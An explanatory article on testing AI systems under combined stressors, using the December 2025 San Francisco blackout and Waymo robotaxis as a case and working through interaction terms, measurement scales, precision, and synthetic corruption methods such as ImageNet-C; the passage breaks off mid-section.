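# Testing AI systems under combined stressors with synthetic data and simulation

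## What combined stress tests are and what they can show

A combined stress test exposes a system to two or more adverse conditions, either at once or in sequence. Engineers run these tests on image classifiers, language models, robots, driving software and financial models, because a system that can handle fog, a faulty sensor and a surge in demand separately may still fail when they occur together. Real data on such combinations is scarce, so testers usually have to generate synthetic data or simulate the conditions.

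A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gave an unplanned example of combined stressors. A fire at a PG&E substation blacked out nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's 23 December post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car at a dark signal sometimes requests confirmation from a human before it goes, and waits for an answer. That evening the requests spiked, a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion on already jammed streets.

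Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above their usual volume, and at 5:55 pm the company suspended service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.) But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", as The Voice of San Francisco reported, and that one of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline. Both accounts may be right, since dispatchers hear about the cars that stop,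 while the company also sees the ones that get through.

A test of one car at one dark intersection would probably have gone well. But the cars shared a staff of about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and there weren't enough of them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith also pointed to robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, a kind of gridlock that is hard to clear if a company manages each car as if it were independent of the rest.

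### The basic terms

A *stressor* is a change in input, environment or infrastructure that may lower a system's performance. The dark signals and the crowded streets around them were stressors, as were the power failures at Waymo's own facilities, which led the company to start calling cars back at about 3 pm. The surge in requests is harder to classify because the cars themselves produced it in response to the dark signals, but it was still a stressor for the assistants.

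*Severity* is how strongly a stressor acts, on a stated scale. Waymo wrote that its confirmation practice had worked in smaller outages, so the same stressor became harmful only at higher severity. A tester could measure severity as the number of dark traffic signals the fleet encounters in an hour. The scale need not be physical. In *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), the stressors on groups of language-model agents are contradictory evidence, overload, ambiguity and inconsistency over time, and each takes a value between 0 and 1.

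A combined stress test needs to specify how its stressors combine, as well as which ones it includes. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) describes a test plan for small connected devices with five causes of disturbance, each either on or off, which makes 31 combinations besides normal operation. The plan also varies whether two disturbances start together or staggered, whether they are equally severe, and whether they are temporary or persistent. It includes staggered starts because the first disturbance may have changed the device's state by the time the second begins, and the paper treats this case as harder to learn than a simultaneous start. The stressors in San Francisco were also staggered, with about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests.

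A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations engineers used to build and test a system and the mix it meets in use. For a few hours in December, for example, the share of signals that were dark went from close to zero to very large. A *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values of several variables, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities alone. If signals fail across a district in one hour out of 10,000, and remote assistants fall badly behind in one hour out of 10,000, both could happen together in one hour out of 100 million if they are independent, in one hour out of 10,000 if they always coincide, or never.

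A *tail event* is an event far out in a distribution that rarely or never appears in the available data. What counts as the tail therefore depends on the dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) takes nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, as its reference for what is common. Because 88% of nuScenes scenarios were recorded by day, even ordinary night driving counts as long-tail in that paper.

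### Why ordinary test data hold few combinations

Developers usually test a learned system by measuring its errors on collected data held back from training. This held-out set has roughly the same mix of situations as the training data, so situations that are rare in training are also rare in the test.

For combinations the numbers shrink quickly. Suppose that three conditions are independent and that each is present in 1% of records. They coincide in

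$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

of them, or one record in a million. A test set of 100,000 records then has about a one in ten chance of containing even a single case. To get a hundred cases, which is a modest number for estimating an error rate, a tester would have to collect about 100 million records.

This count is weakest in assuming that the conditions are independent. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that rare features of a road scene often occur together, and in San Francisco the outage took out cellular networks along with the traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's post did not mention phone service, so it is unclear whether this slowed the assistants. If one cause produces all three conditions, they could occur together in as many as one record in a hundred. The combination would then matter far more but be hardly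 any easier to collect, because the cases would all fall on one bad day that most test sets would not include.

Even single rare events are hard to find. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult situations, such as debris on the road, using hand-written rules and a multimodal language model. The search flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The test portion of the resulting dataset has 1,505 clips in 11 categories, an average of about 137 per category. The dataset makes debris much easier to study than raw logs do, but it probably still contains very few clips of debris in a construction zone in heavy rain.

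### Fixed test items and simulated runs

Testers can fill this gap with synthetic data or simulation. *Synthetic data* are test items made by altering real records, sampling a generative model or running a hand-written mechanism. The set of items is fixed, so a system's answer to one item does not affect the next. Every system faces the same items, which makes results easy to repeat and compare.

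A *simulation* is a process that unfolds. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write one step of it as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance at that time, and $f$ is the rule that produces the next state. The behaviour of the system under test is part of $f$. If a car brakes late at one step, it is closer to the truck at the next. Engineers speak of a *closed-loop* simulation when the system's actions change what it meets next in this way.

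Fixed-item tests and simulations differ in whether the system's actions affect what happens next, and both can use real recordings. Xu and colleagues collected clips from real roads and use them as fixed items. The driving system proposes a path for the next five seconds, and its score depends on how close that path comes to paths that human raters have graded from 0 to 10. The proposed path does not change the clip. *Dash2Sim* uses dashcam videos to build a closed-loop driving simulator, in which the system's actions do affect what happens next. NAVSIM, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues discuss, is a hybrid that runs a simulator on recorded scenes in which the surroundings do not react to the car.

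In the case of the blackout, the choice between synthetic images and simulation would have determined whether a test could reveal the backlog of cars waiting for assistance. A tester could take a thousand street images, darken the traffic lights in all of them and add crowds at the crossings, to check whether the software recognises a dead signal under difficult conditions. It mostly would have, since the cars crossed thousands of dead signals on the day. But the images could not show the backlog, however many the tester used. Showing that would take a simulation with many cars, a limited staff of assistants and streets that fill up when cars stand still, so that every waiting car makes the wait longer for others.

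### Existence, comparison and rate

The conclusions people draw from such tests vary widely in strength, and much of the confusion about synthetic evidence comes from mistaking weak ones for strong ones.

The least demanding conclusion is that a failure exists. Corso and colleagues call the search for one *falsification* and define it as finding

$$\mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi,$$

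that is, a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ after which the course of events violates the safety requirement $\psi$, for instance that the car hits nobody. Probability does not appear in the definition. The conditions need only be possible, and the failure must not be an artefact of the simulator. When the robot policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which cope reasonably well with single perturbations, succeed in only 9.2% to 12.9% of attempts under some combinations, that is a finding of this type. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), which also tests robot policies under several perturbations at once, confines its conclusions to controlled perturbations in simulation and leaves arbitrary real-world change out of them.

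To design an existence test, people have to imagine a scenario but don't need to know how likely it is. In the Waymo case, people had already imagined relevant scenarios. Smith called the road conditions unusual but "still foreseeable", and he and Matt Wansley had already asked for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that after a blackout that went wrong, regulators should require proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake.

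A search that finds no failures shows little, because it may have looked in the wrong places. A search that finds one may stop there. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. Repairs can be just as narrow. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can now tell its fleet when a region has lost power, so that the cars cross dark signals without asking anyone. That repair did not address the combination of holiday traffic and a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, when Waymo's cars obstructed traffic again after the show. At one corner, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving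 Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

Claiming that system A withstands stress better than system B requires more of a test, because the ranking on the test has to hold in actual use. Such comparisons are needed. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), medical models with similar leaderboard scores responded very differently to missing inputs, changed formats and misleading distractors, so a buyer who looked only at the leaderboard would have missed the difference. Comparisons can also tolerate some error in the simulation. If the simulated fog is thicker than real fog, both systems do worse than they should, but their ranking may well stay the same.

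The ranking is less reliable when each system has its own weak spot. For example, system A might fail in 1% of runs in rain at night and 30% of runs in rain with a blocked sensor, while system B fails in 10% of both. If the two conditions are weighted equally, A fails in 15.5% of runs and B in 10%, so B looks better. But if rain at night is nine times as common as rain with a blocked sensor, A's failure rate drops to 3.9% and A looks better. The tester can ignore how common the conditions are only when one system does better under all of them. The health study averages five stress tests into one robustness score, which is a reasonable summary, but a hospital that sees one of the five problems daily should look at that test separately.

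The most demanding claim is a rate: the system fails once in N uses. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

The term in braces is 1 for a sequence of disturbances that ends in failure and 0 for any other, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all sequences, weighted by their probability. Those weights come from a model of the disturbances, built from data or expert judgement, and the answer is only as good as that model. Suppose a car fails in half of all simulated runs in which three particular conditions coincide. If they coincide on one trip in a million, the combination causes one failure in two million trips. If a common cause makes them coincide on one trip in a thousand, the same test result implies one failure in 2,000 trips.

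The share of items a system fails on a stress-test set does not measure how often it would fail in use, because the people who built the set chose how many hard cases to include. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving benchmark of 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as unusual, warns that its proportions are "not the natural frequency of events in routine driving".

Real incidents can mislead in the same way. Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by its 7,000 dark signals doesn't give the rate at which its cars got stuck at them. Waymo told the regulator that not all of the stops happened at dark signals, and the 7,000 are successful crossings rather than attempts. Even a correct rate for that day would apply only to blackouts. Estimating failures per year would also require knowing how often a third of the city loses power for an evening, and a single blackout is very little evidence for that.

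## How the effects of several stressors combine

Suppose an image classifier correctly labels 98% of clean pictures, 93% of pictures taken in fog and 93% of pictures taken through a dirty lens. Each stressor lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. The simplest guess is that the two losses add up, so accuracy would be 88% on pictures taken in fog through a dirty lens. The actual accuracy may be higher or lower, and its difference from that guess is the interaction of the stressors.

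### The additive prediction and the interaction

Write $Y_0$ for performance on clean input, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ for performance under each stressor alone, and $Y_{AB}$ for performance under both. The additive prediction subtracts both separate losses from the clean score:

$$\hat{Y}_{AB} = Y_0 - (Y_0 - Y_A) - (Y_0 - Y_B) = Y_A + Y_B - Y_0.$$

The *interaction* is the actual result minus this prediction:

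$$I = Y_{AB} - \hat{Y}_{AB} = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0.$$

If $I$ is negative, the stressors do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, and if it is positive, they do less. Many authors call the negative case super-additive and the positive case subadditive, because they are describing the loss rather than the score. If the classifier correctly classifies 86% of the foggy pictures taken through the dirty lens, $I$ is −2 points, which means that fog lowers accuracy by 5 points with a clean lens and by 7 points with a dirty one.

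Scores under combined stressors can be compared with more than the additive prediction. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that take text, sound and images together, compares them with scores on clean input and under the worst single stressor. Damage to several inputs at once consistently lowered scores compared with clean input. But Gemini 3 Flash scored no lower under any of the 29 joint conditions than under the worst single one, which dropped words from the text. These results are compatible because they use different baselines. In the same way, a classifier that scored 90% under fog and dirt would do worse than on clean input or under either stressor alone, but better than the additive prediction. The comparison with the worst single condition also depends heavily on severity, since light damage to two inputs may well do less harm than heavy damage to one.

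### Why passing each test alone is not enough

A system that passes tests under each stressor alone won't necessarily pass when the stressors are combined. Drenkow and Unberath (2026) argue in *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness* that results from isolated distortions don't transfer easily to real conditions in which several factors interact. Developers who want to argue that separate passes are enough rely on several premises, which fail for different reasons.

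A system that passes under each stressor alone can fail under several at once, even if the stressors don't interact, because a pass only means that the loss was small enough to stay above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a classifier scores 98% with no stressors. It passes in fog (93%) and with a dirty lens (93%), but the additive prediction for both together is 88%, a fail. A third stressor that takes off another 5 points lowers the prediction to 83%.

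It also assumes that a stressor is as strong in combination as it is alone. *Beyond Additive Composition* (2026) tested this on 200 clean images with artificial darkness and snow. It raised the darkening setting from 0.3 to 0.5 at snow opacities between 0 and 0.8, then reversed the roles of the two stressors. The same increase in one stressor's setting changed the pixels by markedly different amounts depending on how much of the other was present, and snow altered the effect of darkening differently from how darkening altered the effect of snow. The experiment measured changes in the images, not classifier error. Still, it means that "fog at severity 3" may be weaker or stronger in a combined test than in a test of fog alone. The order in which stressors are applied can matter too, because blurring a noisy image smears the noise, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves the noise sharp.

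The most dangerous assumption is that a system will cope with combined stressors as well as it copes with each one alone. For example, a car may be able to detect obstacles by either camera or radar. If fog blinds the camera, the radar takes over, and if an electrical fault disables the radar, the camera takes over. Detection stays at 98% in both tests. When both stressors occur together, detection drops to almost nothing, and the interaction $I$ is close to −98 points. Each single-stressor test measured how well the backup sensor worked, not how badly the stressor affected the other sensor. Without an assumption about how effects combine, even perfect results on every single-stressor test put no lower limit on the joint result.

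In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested how well neural networks trained on single image alterations handle several at once. They trained image classifiers on untouched images and on images with one of six alterations: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation or a swirl. They then tested the classifiers on 160 sequences of two to six alterations. The three datasets contained handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces, for which random guessing is correct about 2%, 10% and 0.3% of the time, respectively.

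With one alteration, accuracy was close to that of a network trained and tested on clean images. With two it was lower but far above chance, and with three it was still fairly good. With five or six, networks trained in the ordinary way rarely beat chance. Part of that decline is unavoidable, since enough blur and noise destroy the picture. But the ordinary networks also fell short of their clean accuracy on pairs that destroy no information, such as a rotation followed by an inversion. A modular network, with a separate component to undo each alteration, mostly did better, though someone has to tell it which alterations are present. Its results also varied a lot between training runs, and the main charts show only one run of three, which Mason and colleagues chose as the most instructive. *A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (2024) reports that,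 on a larger set of photographs, existing training methods lost about 10% in accuracy on mixed corruptions compared with single ones.

Neither result shows the sign of the interaction, because accuracy can fall as stressors are added even if the combined loss equals or is less than the sum of the losses from each stressor alone.

### Scales, floors and saturation

The shortfall of 2 points in the fog example depends on measuring in percentage points. Statisticians often prefer odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 98% is odds of 49 to 1, and 93% is about 13.3 to 1, so each stressor divides the odds by about 3.7. If both do so, the odds fall to 3.6 to 1, an accuracy of 78%. The actual 86% is much better than that. In terms of *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turn division into subtraction, the additive prediction is

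$$2.59 + 2.59 - 3.89 = 1.28,$$

the actual value is 1.82, and the interaction is about +0.5. The same four accuracies give a negative interaction on one scale and a positive one on the other.

Percentage points and log-odds are both valid scales. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long known this issue as the interaction scale. Percentage points are usually the right choice for anyone who has to deal with the failures, because they reflect the number of errors. Among 1,000 pictures with both stressors, there are 140 errors, whereas the sum of the separate effects predicts 120. Log-odds are better for testing whether one stressor changes how the other works. Suppose the classifier gets each picture right by some margin, and each stressor reduces that margin by a fixed amount. The first stressor causes few errors because most pictures had margin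 to spare. The second causes more because the first has already reduced the margins. The loss in percentage points therefore accelerates even though neither stressor has strengthened the other.

The sign of the interaction doesn't depend on the scale if stressor A has no effect alone. In that case $Y_A = Y_0$, so the additive prediction is $Y_B$ on any scale that rises with accuracy, such as points or odds. A combined result below $Y_B$ is then a negative interaction on all of these scales. The car with two sensors is an example, and claims of this type are the most trustworthy.

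Scores near chance can't fall much further. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. If a model scores 70% on clean questions and two stressors each lower its score by 30 points, the additive prediction for both together is 10%. A model reduced to guessing still scores 25%, so $I$ is +15. This is a floor effect and doesn't show that the stressors weaken each other. *Saturation* is the same effect above the floor, when one stressor already makes the model fail most of the items that the other would have made it fail.

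*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The team ran OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, on simulated tasks. It failed 85% of the time with altered lighting alone and 96% with a shifted camera viewpoint alone. The two effects cannot simply add up, because the total failure rate would exceed 100%. For tasks with both stressors, the team's risk model estimated that removing the lighting change would lower the risk of failure by 4 percentage points, removing the viewpoint shift would lower it by 19, and removing both would lower it by 86, close to the measured 85.

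Repairing both stressors therefore gains 63 points more than the two separate repairs, which sounds like the opposite of saturation. In fact it is the same number:

$$(Y_0 - Y_{AB}) - (Y_B - Y_{AB}) - (Y_A - Y_{AB}) = Y_0 - Y_A - Y_B + Y_{AB} = I.$$

When stressors together cause less harm than the sum of their separate harms, removing them all helps more than the sum of the gains from removing each one alone. A positive interaction is therefore not necessarily desirable. An engineer who repaired only the lighting would see almost no improvement and might wrongly conclude that lighting doesn't matter. Another robot model in the study, π0.5, reacted mainly to blur, and its losses under the same kinds of stressors were nearly additive. Interactions depend on the system as well as the stressors, so testers can't assume that a given pair of stressors will interact the same way in every system.

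### Non-native English with typing errors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, studied two stressors that often occur together. One program rewrote test questions as a beginner in English might phrase them, in eight versions for speakers of Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Another inserted typing errors at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, partly by replacing characters with ones from neighbouring keys. Four language models answered the questions in clean English, with each stressor alone and with both. The study's interaction term has the same sign as $I$.

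On tests with a fixed correct answer, the joint loss was usually close to the sum of the separate losses or below it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the losses were almost exactly additive, with an average interaction of 0.1 points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, the interaction was small and positive for all four models. The largest reported interactions were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the highest typo rate, averaged over the eight language versions. The interaction was computed before rounding.

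| Model | Clean | Non-native English | Typos | Both | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 66.0 | 65.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 60.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 | 49.8 | +1.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 29.5 | +12.8 |

Liu and colleagues report an interaction of about 0.108, or 10.8 points, for GPT-5.2 and group it with LLaMA as a case of strong saturation, but their table does not support this. Its cells give an interaction of 0.005 at the heaviest typo rate and almost exactly zero on average over the three rates. For the other three models, averaging the cells over languages and typo rates reproduces the figures in the text (0.013, 0.004 and 0.112). The 0.108 is therefore probably a mistake, and the table is best read as showing that GPT-5.2's losses on MMLU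 are additive.

LLaMA's figure follows from its cells, but it depends heavily on the clean score $Y_0$. This score enters the formula for $I$ with a coefficient of one, so a 10-point error in it produces a 10-point error in the interaction for all eight languages and all three typo rates. LLaMA's clean score is 69.2%, identical to Qwen's, but at the lightest typo rate LLaMA loses 10.5 points while the other models lose between 0.6 and 2.0. LLaMA may really be that sensitive to a few typos, or its clean score may be wrong. A comparison that leaves out the clean score suggests a much weaker effect. Between the lightest and heaviest typo rates, LLaMA loses 8.6 points in standard English and 5.4 in non-native English, an interaction of +3.2. This still looks like saturation, but the effect is a quarter of the size.

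Results on open-ended tasks were more mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, GPT-4o graded the answers, and average scores on clean inputs were between 3.5 and 4.4. The two stressors together lowered scores by more than the sum of their separate effects for GPT-5.2 (an interaction of −0.21) and DeepSeek (−0.15), while the interaction was near zero for LLaMA and +0.12 for Qwen. Non-native English alone lowered GPT-5.2's score by 0.47, and heavy typos alone lowered it by 0.22. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the interaction was positive for GPT-5.2 (+8.4 points) but still negative for DeepSeek (−6.3). The interaction therefore depends on the task, even for the same model and pair of stressors.

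On AlpacaFarm, where the grader chooses between the model's answer and a reference answer, all four interactions were negative, from −0.8 to −5.1 points. The largest was for GPT-5.2, even though heavy typos alone lowered its score by only 0.9 points. The choice of scale is unlikely to explain this, because a stressor that does almost nothing alone should add almost nothing on any scale. Sampling noise might explain it. Liu and colleagues give standard deviations, but these describe the spread across language versions and typo rates. All of those conditions share the same clean score, so a small spread among them does not make the average precise.

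### Prompt constraints that help alone

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) varied three features of coding prompts. The prompt asked for the code in plain form, inside JSON or inside XML (two formats that other programs can read easily). It gave the model no role, the role of a developer or the role of a senior Python expert. It also contained no pressure, a mild appeal to be thorough, or a story about a production outage with jobs at stake. The team tested all 27 combinations, a full factorial design. Five older OpenAI models each attempted the same 164 programming problems once per combination, for 22,140 attempts in all.

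For the eight combinations with all three constraints active, the team predicted the pass rate by adding the three separate effects to the clean rate, then compared it with the actual rate. GPT-4o-mini fell short of the prediction in all eight, by 3.0 to 12.2 points and by 7.6 on average. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, and five of its eight shortfalls were larger than 2 points. The newer GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 and 1.3 points above the prediction. The team left out the fifth model, o3-mini, because its clean score was anomalously low at 59.8%, compared with at least 77% in every other condition.

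Jadhav and colleagues describe the shortfalls as degradation, which is true only relative to the additive prediction. For GPT-4o-mini, the largest shortfall came from combining JSON, the expert role and mild pressure. The clean score, with no constraints, was 73.8%. JSON alone raised it by 5.5 points and mild pressure alone by 8.5, while the expert role alone lowered it by 2.4, so the prediction was 85.4%. The actual score was 73.2%, or one fewer of the 164 problems solved than in the clean condition. Six of the eight triple combinations beat the clean score, and XML with the expert role and the outage story gave the model's best result in any condition (84.8%). Its worst was 70.1%, a score inferred from the additive figures for the plain developer role alone.

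The study mostly found that gains from separate constraints don't add up. A developer who tested each constraint separately would have expected an improvement of nearly 12 points from combining them and got none. This is different from stressors making each other worse. It may partly be a ceiling effect, because each constraint alone can help the model solve some problems it would otherwise get wrong, but a problem solved with the help of both counts only once. For GPT-4o, adding the separate effects of XML and mild pressure predicted a score of 94.5%, higher than any of the five models scored in any condition. Jadhav and colleagues excluded o3-mini partly because of ceiling effects, but milder ones probably affect the models they kept.

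They call their measure a three-way interaction. In statistics that term normally means what remains after one has accounted for every pair, and their measure includes the pairs. With three stressors A, B and C,

$$Y_{ABC} - (Y_0 + \Delta_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C) = I_{AB} + I_{AC} + I_{BC} + I_{ABC},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change under one stressor alone, $I_{AB}$ is the two-stressor interaction defined earlier, and $I_{ABC}$ is the three-way interaction proper. The difference matters for test design. If the pairs account for the shortfall, then tests of pairs would have found it, and nobody needs to run all the triples.

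The study's averages allow a rough split between pairwise and three-way effects for GPT-4o-mini with JSON. JSON alone scored 79.3%. With one further constraint the average was about 75.5%, 6.7 points below the additive prediction of 82.2%. With two further constraints it was 74.4%, 10.7 points below the additive prediction. Every triple with JSON contains two pairs with JSON, which together would contribute about −13.4 points, more than the entire shortfall. The remaining pair and the three-way term therefore have a slightly positive combined effect. This suggests that the problem with JSON appeared once a second constraint was added, and that the third added little.

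The advice from Jadhav and colleagues to prefer XML to JSON also needs care, because it is based on GPT-4o-mini, where the average shortfall was 10.7 points with JSON and 4.6 with XML. The pattern reversed in GPT-4o, where the shortfall was about 1.1 with JSON and 7.3 with XML. GPT-4o still had a higher absolute score with XML in every matching triple, because XML alone had helped it so much. A developer should choose the prompt with the better total score, even if its shortfall is larger.

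### How precise such estimates are

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four scores. If accuracy is around 80% and each of the four conditions uses its own independent set of 164 items, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{164}} \approx 0.12,$$

or about 12 points either way. Most of the interactions that Liu and Jadhav report are smaller than that.

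The measure for three constraints, $Y_{ABC} - Y_A - Y_B - Y_C + 2Y_0$, is less reliable because it counts any error in the clean score twice. If GPT-4o-mini's clean score was 3 points too low by chance, all eight of its triple interactions came out 6 points too negative. Because all eight use the same clean score, eight negative results are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be. With independent items, the margin of error for one such measure is about 17 points.

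Using the same problems in every condition narrows these margins, because a problem that is hard in all conditions cancels out. Jadhav and colleagues did this. They compared GPT-4o-mini under the outage story alone (82.9%) with its worst triple combination (73.2%) by McNemar's test, which uses only the problems whose results differ between the two conditions. The odds ratio of 3.67 implies that the model passed 22 problems only under the outage story and 6 only under the triple combination. The margin on the 9.8-point difference is therefore about 6 points. It would have been about 9 if the two conditions had used separate problems.

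If pairing helps the interactions to the same degree, the margin for a single triple falls from 17 points to about 12, and the margin for the average over GPT-4o-mini's eight triples is about 10. The headline shortfall of 12.2 points only just reaches its margin, and the average of 7.6 does not. About 70% of the remaining variance in that average comes from the single clean condition. The study's tests don't resolve this, because each compares two conditions and none tests an interaction. The comparison with an odds ratio of 3.67 is also between the best single constraint and the worst triple, which were picked after the results were known, so the gap is partly luck.

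Picking the largest result also exaggerates the headline number. If there were no real interaction, the most negative of eight independent estimates would on average be 1.4 standard errors below zero, or nearly 9 points here. The bias is smaller in this study because the eight estimates share several scores, but the true interaction for the worst combination is still probably less than 12.2 points.

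The contrast between the model families is more believable than any single interaction. Across all 27 conditions, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 varied by only 6 to 7 points, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o varied by 13 to 15, and this comparison doesn't depend on the clean score. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training of GPT-4.1 to follow instructions made it steadier. That explanation is plausible but remains a guess, since there are only two models per family.

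Measuring a two-stressor interaction to within 3 points, for a model that answers 80% of items correctly, would take about 2,700 independent items per condition, or perhaps 1,300 if pairing helps as much as it did here. Testers who can't run that many can still reduce the error where it is largest, for example by averaging scores over several harmless rewordings of the clean prompt.

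## Three ways of making synthetic test data

To estimate an interaction between stressors, a tester needs test items for every condition, including the one that combines the stressors. Testers can make these items by altering real records, sampling a generative model or running a hand-written mechanism. The three methods differ in where the correct answer comes from. An altered photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", a generative model produces the label along with the rest of the item, and a hand-written mechanism computes the label.

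### Altering real records

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that later image test sets followed. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 versions of every picture. The photograph and its label stay fixed while the corruption and its severity vary. Some details of the corruption are also random, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture.

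To score a classifier on corruption $c$, they add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes corruptions of unequal difficulty more comparable. Over the 15 corruptions, the error of ResNet-50, a newer network, averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. But ResNets also made fewer errors on clean pictures, and when Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the rise in error above the clean rate, they found hardly any progress. Their definition of robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but their score weights all corruptions equally, so frost on the lens counts as much as motion blur.

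The severity numbers are not comparable across corruptions. *DISTRACT* (2026), which degrades video in a similar way, uses severity only to rank levels within one type of corruption and does not claim that level 3 blur looks as bad as level 3 noise. A joint test "at level 3" may therefore mostly test one of its two stressors. *DISTRACT* also reuses the same random noise pattern in every condition. This is worth copying in combined tests, because measuring an interaction requires comparing four conditions, and different noise in each would add error.

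The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), open-source software from the company Kitware, lets testers set such parameters themselves. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* describes alterations that imitate effects arising before, during and after image capture, including fog, air turbulence, sensor noise and lens distortion. The tester loads a model and a dataset, applies an alteration at a range of settings and looks for the point where the model's accuracy breaks down. In a work of the same title, two Kitware engineers, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), demonstrate this on object detection in aerial images. They call field data the gold standard and present NRTK as a complement to it. Both sources come from the developer, and neither compares NRTK results with field results.

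To apply two stressors together, the tester feeds the output of one alteration into the other, and then the order counts. Let $B$ be a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, $x$ the picture, and $n$ random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent from pixel to pixel. Blurring first and adding noise second gives $B(x) + n$. The reverse order gives

$$B(x + n) = B(x) + B(n).$$

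The scene is equally blurred in both pictures, but averaging nine noise values cuts the noise's standard deviation to $\sigma/3$. The same two stressors at the same settings therefore produce one picture with three times as much noise as the other.

For a camera, the order of the stressors can follow the physics. *CURE* (2026) applies blur, then noise, then JPEG compression, because the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, and the image is compressed last. ImageNet-C contains a small combination of this kind, since Hendrycks and Dietterich saved its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noisy ones also have some compression. If the order is unknown, it is better to test both orders and report the scores separately, because picking the order at random for each picture averages two different conditions into one score. *Blind Ultrasound Image Enhancement via Self-Supervised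 Physics-Guided Degradation Modeling* (2026) does use random order, but for training data, where variety helps. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) asks testers to state the order in every case.

### When the answer does not survive

An altered record is a fair test only if its original label is still right and the input still contains the evidence for that label. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object completely.

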